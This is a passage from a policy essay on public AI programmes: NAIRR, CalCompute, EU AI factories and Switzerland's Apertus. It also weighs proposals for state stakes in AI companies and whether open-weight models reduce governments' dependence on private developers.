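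Public electricity is a well-known precedent for the cost benchmark. Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power stations to serve as a "yardstick" for private electricity prices, and in 1934 the Tennessee Valley Authority began selling cheap power in the American South. Nearby private companies cut their rates, but they also complained that the yardstick was false because the authority paid little tax and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control. A public AI programme that runs on donated computing would have the same problem, because its accounts would not show what the computing was worth.

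Public compute, meaning computing capacity that a public body owns, funds or allocates, mainly helps researchers who would otherwise have to ask a company for it. A public model helps an agency that uses AI every day, because the agency can keep working if its supplier raises prices or withdraws. A public stake in a private developer gives the state a share of the profits and, if the stake is large enough, a say in what the company does, but it provides neither public compute nor a public model.

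Lindblom wrote about governments' dependence on private investment for growth, and none of these replaces that investment. If Amazon and Microsoft halved their construction plans, building a national language model would not create enough jobs for the electricians who lost work. To replace those jobs, governments would have to build at something like the companies' scale.

### The programmes so far

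The largest American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data and models supplied by federal agencies and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it also reached 6,000 students.

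The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making the programme permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego, which will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for all the agency's AI work, including NAIRR.

California's SB 53 provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported in December that the group planning it was still preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources. Some of the state's colleges have moved faster. According to Echelman's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), they are setting up their own data centres and designing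 rivals to ChatGPT, though they still use commercial providers.

The European Union has chosen 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups, smaller companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion, much of it from private investors, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

Switzerland has gone furthest with a public model. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two federal universities, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check how they made it.

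The last column of the table shows how long American spending on data centres, which Furman estimates at $840 billion a year, would take to match each programme's funding.

| Programme | Money | Capacity | Users | Equivalent private spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Lent by agencies and companies | About 900 teams and educators | 22 minutes |
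| All NSF work on AI | $655 million requested for 2027 | Includes NAIRR | Researchers and students | 7 hours |
| CalCompute | Awaiting a plan | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion, 2021–2027 | 19 sites | Start-ups, smaller firms, researchers | 5 days |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | €20 billion, public and private | Up to 500,000 chips | None yet | 10 days |
| Apertus | At least 20 million Swiss francs for the wider research initiative, plus computing time | About 4,000 chips for the main training run | Anyone can download it | 15 minutes |

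The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public programmes, because much private spending pays for answering customers' requests, and a government does not need to serve the whole market. It might also accept a model that is a year out of date. At the rate of progress that Carollo and colleagues cite, NSF's whole AI budget request would be just about enough to match two $1 billion training runs a year later, with nothing left for salaries, failed experiments or other research. A rich country could therefore afford a national model a year behind the frontier, but not on the budgets that most of these programmes have now.

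### Three proposals for public ownership

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

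OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed willing to give up a stake in the company, and reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a national fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42 billion at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. By late September Trump had become vaguer. In an interview, he ruled out nationalising the companies but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026).

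Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Fortune puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. According to his office's summary, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work.

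Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the companies would presumably have to pay the same dividend on the other half of their shares, bringing the total to $700 billion a year. That is almost as much as the country spends on data centres, and OpenAI, as Saunders points out in *The Week Washington Found the Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable*, is reportedly losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. Large dividends would therefore compete with the investment that officials fear losing. The tax might also deter investors before it took effect, as Przeworski and Wallerstein's model predicts for any tax that owners anticipate.

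The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes splitting a failed developer in two. Its research would continue in national laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run its computing like a water or electricity utility. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and investors would get no generous payout.

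Waiting for a company to fail before taking it over avoids much of the problem of anticipation, since its investors have little left to withhold by then. But Schneier and Sanders also describe the leading models as nearly identical commodities and say competitors only a few months behind give similar ones away. If so, the public would lose less from a bankruptcy than their phrase "too valuable to let die" suggests. The better reason to take over a failed laboratory would be to keep its staff together, but civil service pay would make that difficult.

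Lindblom expected private enterprise to stay off the agenda, yet a Republican president and a socialist senator were both discussing partial public ownership of some of the country's most valuable companies. This counts against a strict reading of his claim about grand issues. But neither plan had become law, and Trump's would not necessarily have given the public any control over what the companies do. Opposition also crossed party lines. Saunders reports that at least a dozen Republican offices came out against Trump's idea. Senator Josh Hawley, who was open to taxing the companies, said that public ownership would "combine the worst of the big bureaucrats with the Big Tech monopolist".

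### Would a shareholding state protect the companies?

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when a new rule reduces the company's value. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook the "civic dividends".

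The 5% stake Altman proposes would only slightly increase the federal government's financial interest in profits, because corporate tax already takes $21 of each $100 of taxable profit. The stake would entitle the government to about $4 of the remaining $79, raising its total to about $25. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would raise the total to about $60, nearly triple the amount from tax alone.

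Experience with public ownership in other industries is mixed. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the company's supervisory board. In October 2015, weeks after American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, the premier's office asked the company to check a draft of his speech about the scandal. But prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the money went to the state. Volkswagen also employs more than 100,000 people there, so politicians would have had reason to treat it gently even without the shares.

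Annual payments to voters could matter more than the government's own income. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half in 2016, and the next governor, Mike Dunleavy, won in 2018 after promising to restore it. Alaska's fund invests around the world, so a stricter rule for oil companies in Alaska hardly affects the next dividend, but Sanders's fund would hold the companies it was supposed to restrain. Any safety rule that reduced their value might reduce every household's payment and extend Lindblom's automatic punishment to voters who have no job to lose.

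The fund could avoid this by selling its AI shares and buying a broad range of investments, but it would then lose the votes meant to give the public control. The bill's two aims therefore conflict. A government that mainly wants to share the profits would do better with a diversified fund or an ordinary tax.

In his September interview, Trump boasted that the government had made about $60 billion on Intel and repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business. But he had opposed regulating AI long before anyone proposed a stake, so we can't tell from the interview whether owning shares makes officials more protective.

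### Suppliers, upkeep and political misuse

Most of the public programmes rely on the industry they might replace. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised the NAIRR pilot a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a generous gift to university researchers, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would use it up in ten hours. NSF is paying $75 million towards a set of open models for scientists, and Nvidia is contributing $77 million. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips.

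A donor can stop giving, and researchers who hope for more donations may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the donor. There is no evidence that NAIRR's partners have interfered in this way. Still, a programme that relies on donations cannot give a government much leverage over the donors. Buying the chips would end the dependence on donors, though the government would still depend on Nvidia.

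Public models also go out of date quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard, imagines a government taking control of a developer step by step. In this scenario, any model the government seizes falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. Key researchers leave because they are rich enough not to need the job, and the rest work less hard, so the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Saunders reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has a similar doubt, because he thinks the federal personnel system lacks the expertise to run such a laboratory.

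The scenario is a thought experiment about coercing a successful company, so it applies less well to a laboratory that was public from the start. Schneier and Sanders cite the government's record in spaceflight and nuclear power as evidence that public research can lead the world. jhallard also accepts that some military uses need reliability more than the newest model. The same is probably true of most government work, though an agency defending its software against attackers may need a model as new as theirs.

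Political misuse is the objection that more funding is least able to address. A president who controlled the only model used in public offices could make it slant its answers or use it to watch opponents. A federal court's finding that the administration had punished Anthropic for public criticism makes this danger credible, although an appeals court took a different view of the government's motive. Publishing the weights and training data, as the Swiss did, would help outsiders detect slanted answers, but preventing secret surveillance would require laws that bind whoever supplies the model. The risk of misuse is also greater with a single national laboratory than with several universities that run their own systems.

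### Do open-weight models already provide an exit?

A government may not need to build its own model if it can download an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the developer cannot switch off copies others have already made. Saunders notes that the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of its GLM-5.2 within a day of Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

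The gap in quality is now small for most purposes. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American laboratories led their Chinese competitors by about seven months. By August, Schneier and Sanders thought that open-source and Chinese competitors were only a few months behind.

These models weaken the case for training a national model from scratch. They strengthen a government's bargaining position more than Apertus does, and the taxpayer pays only to run them. But the companies that publish them could stop at any time, leaving the government with a model that would fall further behind. Some agencies will not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work. And a government that runs a downloaded model on a rented cloud still depends on the cloud provider, even though it no longer depends on the developer.

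Open-weight models and public compute therefore work better together. A government could keep enough of its own machines to run its essential services, test each new open-weight model on them, and pay for further training where needed. That would cost far less than competing at the frontier. The government might also fund an open national model in case companies stopped publishing theirs. It would still have to deal with the leading developers for the few tasks that require the best model.

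### Signs of a changed bargaining position

Numbers of users and published papers show that a programme is useful to researchers, but they provide little evidence of whether a government has become harder to pressure. Prices and contract terms are better evidence. For example, some of California's colleges might be able to serve students from their own data centres while others cannot. If commercial providers then offer the first group lower prices or shorter contracts, having an alternative has given those colleges leverage. Researchers would have to compare colleges of similar size, because large customers get discounts anyway.

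An interruption would be a more demanding test. When Anthropic switched off its newest models in June, an agency with a working substitute could have carried on. A supplier would find it harder to insist on its terms if it knew the agency had already successfully rehearsed moving to a substitute.

The most direct evidence would come from a dispute over regulation. If a developer threatened to withdraw its product from a country over a proposed rule, and ministers kept the rule after advisers told them public offices could manage without the product, the public alternative would probably have made the difference. Similar countries without a public alternative should give in to such threats more often. If they did not, ministers may have kept the rule because they never believed the threat, or because voters cared too much about the rule for anyone to drop it.

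A government with an excellent public model might still give way if companies threatened to cancel data centres, because a substitute model doesn't help a minister who fears losing construction jobs. If it did give way, the government would have become less dependent on the companies as suppliers, but it would still need their investment as much as before.
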